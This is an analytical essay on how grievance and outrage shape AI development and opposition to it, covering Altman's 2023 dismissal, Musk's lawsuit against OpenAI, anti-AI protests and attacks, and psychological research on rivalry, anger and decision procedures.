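OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled its fast-growing business. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) traces many of the company's conflicts to this structure. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman at a virtual meeting. It also removed its chairman, Greg Brockman, who then quit the company in protest. The directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

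Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that it had hired both men, as Good Morning America recounts. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, signed it. Altman had his job back four days after his dismissal. The letter shows that the staff wanted him, but it is poor evidence of whether he had been honest with the board, because most of them could not have known. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion.

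The new board then set up a committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him. They found that concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the decision. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen the upheaval. They had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. The lawyers found that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

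OpenAI published only this summary, and the review was commissioned by a committee of the new board, which had replaced most of the old directors. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

Toner's account and the review are more consistent than they first seem. Her complaint was about honesty, as WilmerHale found, but she says Altman was dishonest about releases and safety, among other things. A board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it about a product has no good way to estimate the risk *p*, even if it has no objection to the product, so the loss of trust was more than a personality clash. However, neither account shows that the directors wanted to stop a particular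 release.

The summary does not mention anger either. The directors skipped the inquiry that might have corrected a mistaken grievance, but people can also skip an inquiry for fear of leaks. The crisis's clearest effect on a product was to delay the opening of OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots, from that November to January.

### Musk against OpenAI

Rivalry was part of OpenAI from the beginning. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if nobody could prevent advanced AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. By September 2017 the founders had decided they needed far more money and were arguing over who would control a for-profit company. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they feared giving him too much power. He replied that he would stop funding them until they committed to remaining a nonprofit, and that otherwise he was just a fool paying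 for their start-up. These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit or OpenAI's replies to it. Musk left in 2018 after failing to win over OpenAI's other leaders, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

Musk sued in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) describes his complaint that OpenAI had made a "fool" out of him, the same word he had used seven years earlier. He said he donated $38 million to start a charity, whose leaders then enriched themselves through a for-profit arm. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI's other founders replied that Musk had known of the for-profit plans all along. OpenAI also accused him of using the courts to slow a competitor.

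The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took three weeks in the spring of 2026. Jurors heard about Altman's dismissal, Musk's falling-out with the company and Brockman's personal journal, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). On 18 May they took less than two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue, because he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not rule on his underlying grievance, that the founders had misused his donations and broken promises to him, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains.

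Musk vowed to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal might be difficult because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, DW reports. Musk's companies have other cases against OpenAI. In June, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). In September, Musk's AI business, by then called SpaceXAI, settled a competition case with Apple but kept pursuing OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

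The jury's finding about 2021 makes it harder to explain the lawsuit by grievance alone. Musk says he was blindsided, but if he already knew the facts he was angry about, something else must have changed before 2024. ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous and far more valuable, and Musk had started a competing company. Those changes gave him a commercial reason to sue, but they could also have deepened his grievance, because people resent being cut out of a success more than being cut out of a failure.

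### Do people take more risks against a rival?

Gavin Kilduff, a psychologist at New York University, distinguishes rivalry from ordinary competition. Rivals have a history with each other, usually because they are similar and evenly matched and compete repeatedly, and they care more about beating each other than the prize would justify. That describes the heads of AI companies fairly well. But rivalry does not require anger or a belief that the other person has done wrong, so experiments on rivalry are only indirect evidence about grievance.

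*Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) analysed nine seasons of American professional football, covering 2,048 games. On a team's last attempt to advance the ball, the coach can have it kicked away or take the greater risk of trying to keep it. After a touchdown, he can take a nearly certain point or try for two, which works less than half the time. The researchers rated the strength of the rivalry between each pair of teams and adjusted for the score, the time left and many other factors.

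| Risky choice | Against other teams | Against top rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trying to keep the ball on the last attempt | 12.10% | 12.96% |
| Trying for two points | 4.86% | 6.67% |

The first difference is less than one percentage point, although it comes from 35,870 decisions. Neither difference was statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for differences between teams and years. Both are also correlations, and games between rivals might differ from other games in ways the researchers did not measure.

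Their second study was an experiment with 137 University of Arizona students, chosen for their strong loyalty to the school and strong rivalry with Arizona State. Each student played a card game against an opponent who secretly worked for the researchers and wore a hat from either Arizona State or the University of Colorado, for which Arizona fans feel little rivalry. Players turned over cards from a set of 32, earning 10 points for each of the 30 good cards but losing all their points from that round if they drew one of the two bad ones. Students facing the rival turned over an average of 81 cards in four rounds, compared with 69 for the others, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. Their heart rates also rose more, and they reported thinking more about success.

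It is possible to work out whether the extra risk was a mistake. If a player plans to turn over *k* cards, the chance of missing both bad ones is (32 − *k*)(31 − *k*) / (32 × 31), so the expected score is

10*k* × (32 − *k*)(31 − *k*) / 992.

This is highest at 10 or 11 cards, where it is about 47 points. The students facing Colorado averaged about 17 cards a round, which gives 36 points, and those facing Arizona State averaged about 20, which gives 27. Both groups went too far under the rules they had been given, and rivalry made it worse. (In fact the researchers had rigged the game so that a bad card almost never came up in these rounds, and the bolder players did well.)

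The effect might not hold for competition in general. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to compete or not to compete on the same kind of card task. Competition made people more physically aroused but had no overall effect on how much risk they took. Some competitors responded to it as a challenge and others as a threat. This suggests that a contest alone isn't enough to produce the effect, though it isn't a failed replication, because the opponents weren't established rivals.

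Rivalry sometimes improves performance. In an early analysis of a running club's results, Kilduff found that runners finished a five-kilometre race 20 to 30 seconds faster when a rival was present (*Meeting Your Match*, Scientific American). In *When Rivalry Backfires*, Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2025) studied 16,846 programmers in online contests that assigned opponents at random. Programmers did better on average when they faced rivals, but those who were less skilled or in danger of losing status did worse. An AI company about to lose its lead is in a similar position to the programmers in danger of losing status, though writing code in a timed contest is very different from deciding whether to release a model.

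### The wish to win an auction

Gillian Ku, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan proposed a related idea in 2005, called competitive arousal. They argued that a contest can excite people so much that winning becomes the goal, whatever they have to give up. In one of their studies, participants imagined bidding for a unique item after agreeing to pay no more than $150. When someone else bid $150, participants with one remaining opponent reported more excitement and anxiety than those with eight, and were much more likely to exceed their limit. An economist would expect the opposite, because eight interested bidders are better evidence than one that the item is valuable.

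Malhotra (2010), in *The desire to win*, tested whether emphasising winning makes people bid more in real online auctions. Bidders received an email alert when someone outbid them, and he reworded some alerts to emphasise winning. The new wording led to extra bids only when bidders faced both a head-to-head contest and time pressure.

Excitement from outside an auction can also affect bids. Adam, Ku and Lux (2019), in *Auction Fever*, gave students either a stressful, competitive matching task with energetic music or an easy one with soothing music. The students then made sealed bids for jars of coins. Among the 118 with usable heart readings, the stressed students bid about half a standard deviation more. Their winning price for a jar containing €2.37 was €0.46 higher on average, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

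Adam and colleagues acknowledge that some economists doubt auction fever exists. They cite a study in which 41% of eBay auctions for Amazon gift certificates ended above the certificates' face value, but some of those buyers may have overbid out of inattention. The controlled experiments are better evidence, but their stakes were tiny.

According to CBS News' *When Winning Is Everything*, the three researchers named the main causes of competitive arousal in a later article as intense rivalry (especially when there are few competitors), time pressure and an audience. A major AI launch often involves all three. But a bidder decides alone in seconds, while people at AI companies spend weeks or months preparing a release and have colleagues who can object.

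### Looking for the effect in real releases

A company may rush out a product because customers will otherwise go elsewhere, because its leaders want to be first, or because they sincerely think the danger is small. If grievance also influences the decision, the company should hurry more, or test less, when its leaders resent a competitor than when they face an equally dangerous one they don't mind.

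The best-known account of a rushed safety test at OpenAI doesn't fit that prediction. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o because executives wanted to launch it before a Google conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Google is OpenAI's largest competitor, and its leaders have no comparable feud with Altman, so commercial pressure and prestige would explain the hurry without grievance.

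Anthropic's first years are evidence against the simple claim that personal grievance drives AI leaders to deploy sooner. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety, and in 2022 they held back the first version of Claude because they feared speeding up the AI race. Sincere disagreement explains this better than a wish to beat their former colleagues, who launched ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the market. But this was only one decision, and Anthropic has released many models since.

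Musk's behaviour is harder to interpret. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he incorporated xAI the same month. xAI released Grok that November, only four months after announcing itself. Musk may have wanted to beat Altman, but he may also have been rushing to catch up in a fast-growing market, or have sincerely believed that the existing companies were unsafe and that nobody would agree to stop.

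AI executives could be motivated by both personal rivalry and personal advantage, which researchers have sometimes managed to separate in other fields. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) examined contests in which participants could sabotage each other with zero-star ratings. Even pairs who had met many times were more likely to sabotage each other when competing for the same prize, so personal rivalry could not explain all of the sabotage. A study described by Knowledge at Wharton examined more than 7,000 occasions when a leading Formula One driver came up to lap a slower one. It found that both rivalry and personal advantage helped to explain why some slower drivers would not give way.

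There are too few AI launches for a similar analysis. Suppose that a company normally cuts ten days from its safety tests when a competitor is about to launch, and twelve days when its leaders hate that competitor. If testing times otherwise vary with a standard deviation of ten days, it would take about 390 launches against hated competitors and 390 against others to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-day difference. No AI company has made that many major releases. Even if the difference were detected, hatred might not be the cause, because the company could also cut more testing when a competitor was better at winning its customers.

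Musk's claims against OpenAI were about donations and broken promises, so the court never had to decide why the company released any product when it did. Internal documents could be more informative, just as Cruise's messages were informative about the night of its crash. The most useful would be a testing schedule from before a competitor announced its launch, the revised schedule, and anything the executives wrote to each other between the two.

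## Outrage in campaigns against AI development

The head of an AI company can act on a grievance by changing the company's release plans, but people who want AI slowed or stopped usually have to persuade others to do it. So it matters how their anger affects volunteers, bystanders and officials, as well as their own judgment.

### Letters, marches and a locked door

PauseAI wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems until they know how to make them safe. It uses only lawful methods, such as demonstrations and lobbying. Stop AI, a small group from the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent international ban and has blocked the doors of AI companies to get it. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) profiles both groups.

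On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. The offices were closed that Saturday, as KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports, so the blockade can't have delayed OpenAI's work by much. Its main effect was publicity. Guido Reichstadter, who locked the chain, later said the group's blockades had "gotten attention around the world".

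Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness, but in 2026 the jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours. The judge dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, because of free-speech concerns. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. She was probably the first to be sentenced to jail, but Reichstadter was already in jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

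Others have since used similar tactics. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026.

The largest protest from inside the industry was much quieter. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter dated 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

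| Campaign | Method | Demand | Could new evidence change the demand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI | Demonstrations and lobbying | A pause until AI is safe | Yes, if developers could show that it was safe |
| Stop AI | Blockades | A permanent ban | Hardly |
| Employees' letter | Petition to government | Tools for slowing development | Yes, because governments could choose when to use them |

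Stop AI does badly on the last question because it asks for proof that no test could provide, for AI or for anything else. Its co-founder Sam Kirchner objected that the companies "don't have proof that it will stay safe forever".

Anger does not explain all of this. Kaufmyn said that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and had decided to act "with heavy hearts and fear". In the model of deployment, anyone who puts *p* at 20% and thinks *L* includes everyone alive will want a ban, however calm they are. Stop AI's members often cite the 20% estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI. Changing such a person's mind would require disputing the estimate. The experiments after September 2001 suggest that fear, if it affects campaigners' estimates at all, raises them.

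### Threats and attacks

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of threats that the authorities believed came from Kirchner. The next day Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member, and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. He had already posted that he was no longer part of the group. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces a statement in which his former colleagues said they knew of no specific threat but had warned security staff at the major companies. Publicly reporting its own founder to the companies it opposes was much harder for Stop AI than condemning violence, which is easy for any campaign, so it is better evidence that the group meant what it said about nonviolence.

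Two attacks took place within a week in April 2026. Someone fired 13 bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers". A man then threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in the early hours of 10 April and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt.

According to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found him carrying kerosene and a document that discussed "our impending extinction", listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and included a call for Altman to "redeem yourself" if he survived.

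Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026) and said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (Rodríguez, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The document, if he wrote it, contains both a belief about risk and a wish to punish. But the writings of a man who may have been psychotic are poor evidence of how outrage affects anyone else. The attack made no sense as a way to prevent extinction, because OpenAI's other employees and all its competitors would have kept working.

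PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". PauseAI said the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. Stop AI also condemned the violence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

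Researchers disagree somewhat about whether such incidents are connected. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions against treating two attacks as a movement. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* found no demonstrable ties between the attackers, but quotes Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, as saying that "lone wolf" is a misleading label for people embedded in the same online world. In *War Against Technology* (2026), Lubrano places the two attacks in a wider series that includes arson by an anarchist cell in November 2025. But the grievances vary widely. *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, divides grievances about AI into those about the economy, state and institutional power, and social and personal life. Someone who objects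 to a data centre next door, for example, may have no opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction.

### How well anger predicts protest

Psychologists have good evidence that people who perceive an injustice are more likely to take political action. In 2008 Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 effects from earlier research on collective action, such as joining protests and signing petitions. Perceived injustice had an average correlation of 0.35 with collective action, close to the correlations for believing that the group could succeed (0.34) and for identifying with the group (0.38).

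A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in who acts. If half of a population joined a campaign, roughly two-thirds of the people with the stronger sense of injustice would take part, compared with a third of the others. Feelings of injustice, such as anger and resentment, had stronger effects than merely judging that something was unfair. Some of the studies were experiments, which supports the idea that a sense of injustice causes people to act. But many of the studies measured only intentions, which are much easier to form than to carry out.

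Anger may matter less for violence than people assume. In 2011 Nicole Tausch and colleagues surveyed German students who opposed tuition fees, and Muslims in India and Britain. Anger was strongly related to support for lawful protest, but weakly related or unrelated to support for actions such as arson. Contempt and a belief that ordinary protest wouldn't work both predicted support for the extreme actions. These are correlations, and supporting an attack on a questionnaire is very different from carrying one out. If the same pattern holds for AI, a furious crowd outside an AI company is less worrying than a few people who despise its staff and have given up on politics. Stop AI's recent move to demonstrating at San Francisco's City Hall would then be a good sign, as would Kaufmyn's hope of winning over the city's legislators.

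### What disruption does to public support

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) reported six experiments in which people read about or watched protests by movements such as the animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump movements. Some protesters behaved moderately, while others blocked highways, vandalised property or otherwise acted in ways participants found harmful or very disruptive. Participants supported a movement less when it used the extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also became less favourable to its cause. They saw the tactics as immoral, felt less emotionally connected to the protesters and stopped identifying with them. This happened largely regardless of their earlier views, so the tactics put off potential sympathisers as well as opponents.

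In 2022, two of the same researchers and Brent Simpson reported that a movement's radical wing could also help it by increasing support for its moderate wing. In experiments on animal rights and climate change, people thought better of a moderate group when another group in the movement used extreme tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. An extreme agenda did not have this effect. In 2024, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern after the British group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway. People who had become more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation.

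The results are compatible, because an extreme protest can make its own organisers less popular and a more moderate group more popular. Stop AI's blockades could therefore have helped PauseAI. But the moderate group benefits only if people can tell the two apart, and someone who reads that "anti-AI activists" have chained a door may well blame both. After the attack on Altman's home, some online commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist.

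Historical evidence suggests that violent protest is riskier for a campaign than nonviolent protest. Omar Wasow (2020) estimated that nonviolent protests for Black civil rights in the 1960s raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5%, while violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans and probably changed the result of that year's election. But Ryan Enos and colleagues found that local support for spending on public schools rose after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. None of this research concerned AI, and a riot by thousands of people is a poor guide to the effects of a petrol bomb attack by one man. The safest prediction is that attacks on AI executives will draw attention to the campaign against AI but reduce public sympathy for it.

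### Moral conviction and the refusal to compromise

Linda Skitka has spent much of her career studying moral conviction, the belief that one's position on an issue is a matter of fundamental right and wrong. People can feel strongly about an issue such as a tax rate without seeing it as moral, but they behave differently when they do see it that way.

Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis found in 2005 that people wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them on issues they saw as moral. Groups whose members disagreed about a moral issue were also less cooperative and had trouble agreeing even on a procedure for settling it. Timothy Ryan reported in 2017 that people who saw an issue as moral opposed compromise on it and thought worse of politicians who compromised.

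Moral conviction also affects trust in procedures. Before the US Supreme Court ruled in 2006 on a state law that allowed doctors to help terminally ill patients die, Skitka and two colleagues surveyed a national sample. People with stronger moral convictions about the issue trusted the court less to decide it. An earlier study by Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen followed the case of Elián González, a Cuban boy whom federal agents seized from relatives in Miami and returned to his father. People with a strong moral position judged the fairness of the government's methods largely by whether they liked the result.

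Stop AI shows a mild version of this. It had promoted its members' trial as the first time that "normal people" on a jury would consider the threat of extinction. When the jury convicted Kaufmyn, she said the conviction "made me disappointed in humans". The jurors had to decide whether she had trespassed, so they could have convicted her even if they shared all her fears. However, her lawyer planned to challenge part of the sentence in court, which is not a rejection of the legal process.

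A campaign made up of such people may turn down a useful law. Suppose that a ban would remove a risk entirely but has a 5% chance of passing, while compulsory outside testing would remove 40% of the risk and has a 50% chance. Backing the ban removes 5% of the risk on average and backing the tests removes 20%. A campaigner who regards any further development as a crime might still reject the tests as complicity. (She could have a better reason, for example that a weak law would make a strong one harder to pass later.)

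Moral conviction also has benefits. Skitka and others have found that it helps people resist pressure from authorities and from the majority of their peers. An employee who thinks her own company is moving dangerously fast may need such conviction to sign a public letter.

### What the public finds unacceptable

Campaigners often assume that people will object to AI if they learn how dangerous it is. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tested how far risk explains moral objections. In their study, 589 American adults, representative of the population by age, sex and politics, each read descriptions of 12 AI applications from a list of 100. They ticked which of five qualities each application had and rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. The least acceptable was letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons,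 at 1.31, and the most acceptable was thanking an AI assistant, at 6.01.

The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the differences in average acceptability between applications, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. The table shows how much the predicted rating changes if everyone, rather than no one, sees a given quality in an application.

| Quality | Personal uses | Uses by organisations |
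| --- | --- | --- |
| It is risky | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| It creates benefit | +2.72 | +1.05 (not significant) |
| It is dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| It is unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 |
| It reduces accountability | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.99 |

For organisations, an application's predicted rating falls by about half a point when the share of people who call it unnatural rises by 20 percentage points, or when the share who call it risky rises by 32 points.

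The 91.4% is based on averages, which hide a lot of disagreement, as they did in the mock jurors' rankings. Only about 37% of the variation in single ratings came from differences between applications. The figure may also be inflated because the same people judged both the qualities and the acceptability. Somebody who disliked an application may have rated it as risky for that reason, as the affect heuristic would predict. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by giving equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted an application and people who rejected it. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the differences, which is still a lot, but the drop suggests that dislike of an application accounts for part of the original figure.

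The study measured which uses of AI people found acceptable, not what made them angry or whether they thought companies should build more powerful systems. Even so, it suggests that a campaign could gain support most easily by calling AI unnatural or its makers dishonest. Dishonesty can be evidence of danger, as it was with Cruise, but unnaturalness usually isn't. Nearly everyone in the study thought a romantic relationship with a robot was unnatural. A government that followed such reactions could restrict companion robots sooner than ordinary software that was much more likely to kill someone.

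### Anger among opponents of regulation

People who want AI to develop faster also get angry, and some of them have much more money and influence than Stop AI. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI could save lives and that letting people die by slowing it down was "a form of murder". His list of enemies included the ideas of "existential risk" and "tech ethics".

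This argument is partly sound, because delaying a medical AI system that would save lives can lead to deaths, and those lives belong in *B*. But calling the delay murder casts someone as a villain without providing any evidence about *p*. It also makes a three-month safety test sound like a crime, which rules out compromise as firmly as Stop AI's demand for permanent proof.

In 2024, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz explained on a podcast why they supported Donald Trump for president. They criticised the Biden administration's policies on AI and cryptocurrency, and also complained that the president would not meet them ("We attempted and failed") and that the head of the financial regulator had ignored at least half a dozen requests. Mike Masnick, writing on the technology blog Techdirt, considers their sense of offence the most telling part of the conversation. But Masnick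 is hostile to the two investors, and they also had large sums at stake, which would be enough to explain their choice. The refusal to meet them may show that officials weren't listening, but it doesn't show that the administration's rules were bad.

In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, which supported a Californian AI safety law. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for private messages, including some about that law. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. It had some reason to ask, since Encode had filed a brief in the case, but messages about a state law had little to do with Musk's donations. The demand would fit with resentment of Musk having spread to other critics, but an aggressive lawyer might have made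 it without any resentment.

The evidence of bias is therefore of similar quality on both sides. Both have expressed anger in writing, but both also have other motives that would explain most of what they did.

### Is outrage the right response to AI risk?

Several heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that named extinction as a risk of AI. People who favour outrage argue that anyone who builds such a technology without the consent of those it might kill is wronging them, so anger would be apt in Srinivasan's sense. They add that if someone calmly describes the possible death of everyone on Earth, listeners may reasonably conclude that he doesn't believe it. Most voters will never study how AI systems work, and they already judge most other subjects partly by how much the people warning them seem to care. Outrage can also make a company's products embarrassing to use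 and its jobs embarrassing to hold years before any parliament passes a law.

One argument against using outrage in a campaign is that it puts off some of the people the campaign most needs, such as officials and engineers who trust writers less when they sound furious. Another is that outrage spreads more easily than the reasons for it. A campaign could gain a million supporters who are sure that AI companies are evil but can't explain why the technology is dangerous. They would argue the case badly and couldn't tell if new evidence weakened it.

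A harsher reply, from a commentary in Techdirt, is that talk of imminent doom radicalises people and turns abstract fears into threats against those who build AI. The broadcaster KRDO reports that Moreno-Gama had spent time in online spaces about AI risk and had talked of "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. But the same argument would count against true warnings, and people have to be able to warn of real dangers. Suppose a warning reaches 100 million people and one in 50 million responds with violence. The two resulting attacks would be almost no evidence about the other 99,999,998 people or about whether the warning was true.

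Campaigners have some control over that one in 50 million, because they choose whom to blame and how. They can say that a technology might kill everyone without calling the people who work on it murderers, which invites contempt. They can also check whether their case depends on outrage by writing it out without the anger and judging whether it would still persuade a neutral reader. The case for outside safety tests easily passes this check, but a list of executives' addresses fails because it contains no argument.

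Governments can also make the problem worse. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Lubrano warns against treating legitimate concerns about technology as security threats. If Tausch and colleagues are right that people turn to extreme tactics when they lose faith in ordinary ones, restricting groups like PauseAI in response to the attacks would close off the main alternative to violence.

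## Procedures tested against angry judgment

Campaigners can check their own case by rewriting it without the anger, but a furious executive or minister is unlikely to volunteer for that. Organisations can instead require people to explain their reasoning or wait before deciding, train them to see a situation differently, or change how a group collects and combines its members' opinions. Researchers have tested all of these, though not always on angry people. A procedure that makes people less angry or less harsh doesn't necessarily improve their decisions.

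### Having to explain the decision

Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) ran the most direct test in *Sober Second Thought*. Participants watched a video clip that either made them angry or left them in a neutral mood. In what looked like a separate study, they then read fictional injury cases and judged how responsible the defendant was and how much punishment was appropriate. Some participants were anonymous, and others expected to have to justify their judgments.

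Anger made people punish more harshly and pay less attention to the facts, even though the clip had nothing to do with the defendants. Accountability weakened the link between how angry people felt and how harshly they judged, and made them think about the cases in more depth. The results were similar in four cases that differed in the type and severity of harm and in how far the defendant had intended it.

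Lerner's 2014 review of research on emotion adds that the accountable participants felt just as angry as the others. This suggests that a board may be able to limit the effect of its chief executive's anger on a decision by demanding an explanation, even though it can't make the anger go away.

However, the four cases came from one experiment, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The anger was also caused by something unrelated to the cases. An official who is furious with the company she is judging could fill her explanation with its real misdeeds, and it isn't clear that having to write it would make her fairer.

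Most kinds of accountability don't work this well. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded in their review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, that accountability makes people think more self-critically only under fairly strict conditions. Before they form an opinion, people have to learn that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience should be well informed, want accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and judge how they reached the decision rather than how things turned out.

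Telling people that they will have to justify a judgment works better before they read the evidence than after, because they interpret evidence as they read it. In 1985 Philip Tetlock gave participants an essay on affirmative action and asked them what its writer really believed. People tend to take such essays at face value even when they know that someone else chose the writer's position. Participants largely avoided this error if they learned before reading that they would have to justify their answers, but not if they learned only afterwards.

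Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested why the audience matters. People who knew their audience's views shifted their own towards them. People who didn't know had to prepare for objections from any direction, so they considered the issue in a more balanced way. But those who had already committed to a position put most of their effort into defending it.

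Both failures could easily happen in a dispute over AI. A policy director who answers to a chief executive known to hate a competitor has an incentive to recommend whatever hurts that competitor. An official who has to justify a ban the minister has already announced will mostly look for supporting arguments. Emil Michael was in roughly this position when he wrote his memo on Anthropic, three days after Pete Hegseth publicly ordered the result.

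Judging people by results can also make them persist with a failing choice. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had business students invest in a product that then did badly. Students who expected to be judged on their reasoning put less additional money into it than students who expected to be judged on the outcome. Someone who will be judged on results has a reason to keep going until the original choice looks right.

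Accountable professionals may also tell their colleagues what those colleagues want to hear. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found that accountability could lead managers to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. An advertising agency's research department is likely to favour numbers and its creative department empathy, so requiring both to justify their views could make them disagree more. The same might happen to an AI lab's safety and sales teams if each answered only to its own head.

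In an interview published in Government Executive (2017), Tetlock warned that accountability to too many people can cause "analysis paralysis". A company that had to satisfy a dozen hostile audiences before releasing anything might never release a good product.

### Waiting before deciding

Economists have used the ultimatum game to test whether sleeping on a decision changes it. One player proposes how to split €10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting a low offer means paying to punish someone for being unfair.

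Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students play this game. Half of the responders could answer an offer immediately, while the others first had to fill in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran an online experiment with 1,250 people. Their responders answered an offer at once, and 24 hours later got an unexpected chance to change their answer. Some played for cash, and others for tickets in a lottery with six prizes of €500.

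| Experiment and offer | Length of wait | Rejected without waiting | Rejected after waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grimm and Mengel, €1 of €10 | 10 minutes | 100% | 34% |
| Grimm and Mengel, €2 of €10 | 10 minutes | 84% | 25% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, €2 of €10 in cash | 24 hours | 42.6% | 39.4% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 2 of 10 lottery tickets | 24 hours | 27.7% | 20.5% |

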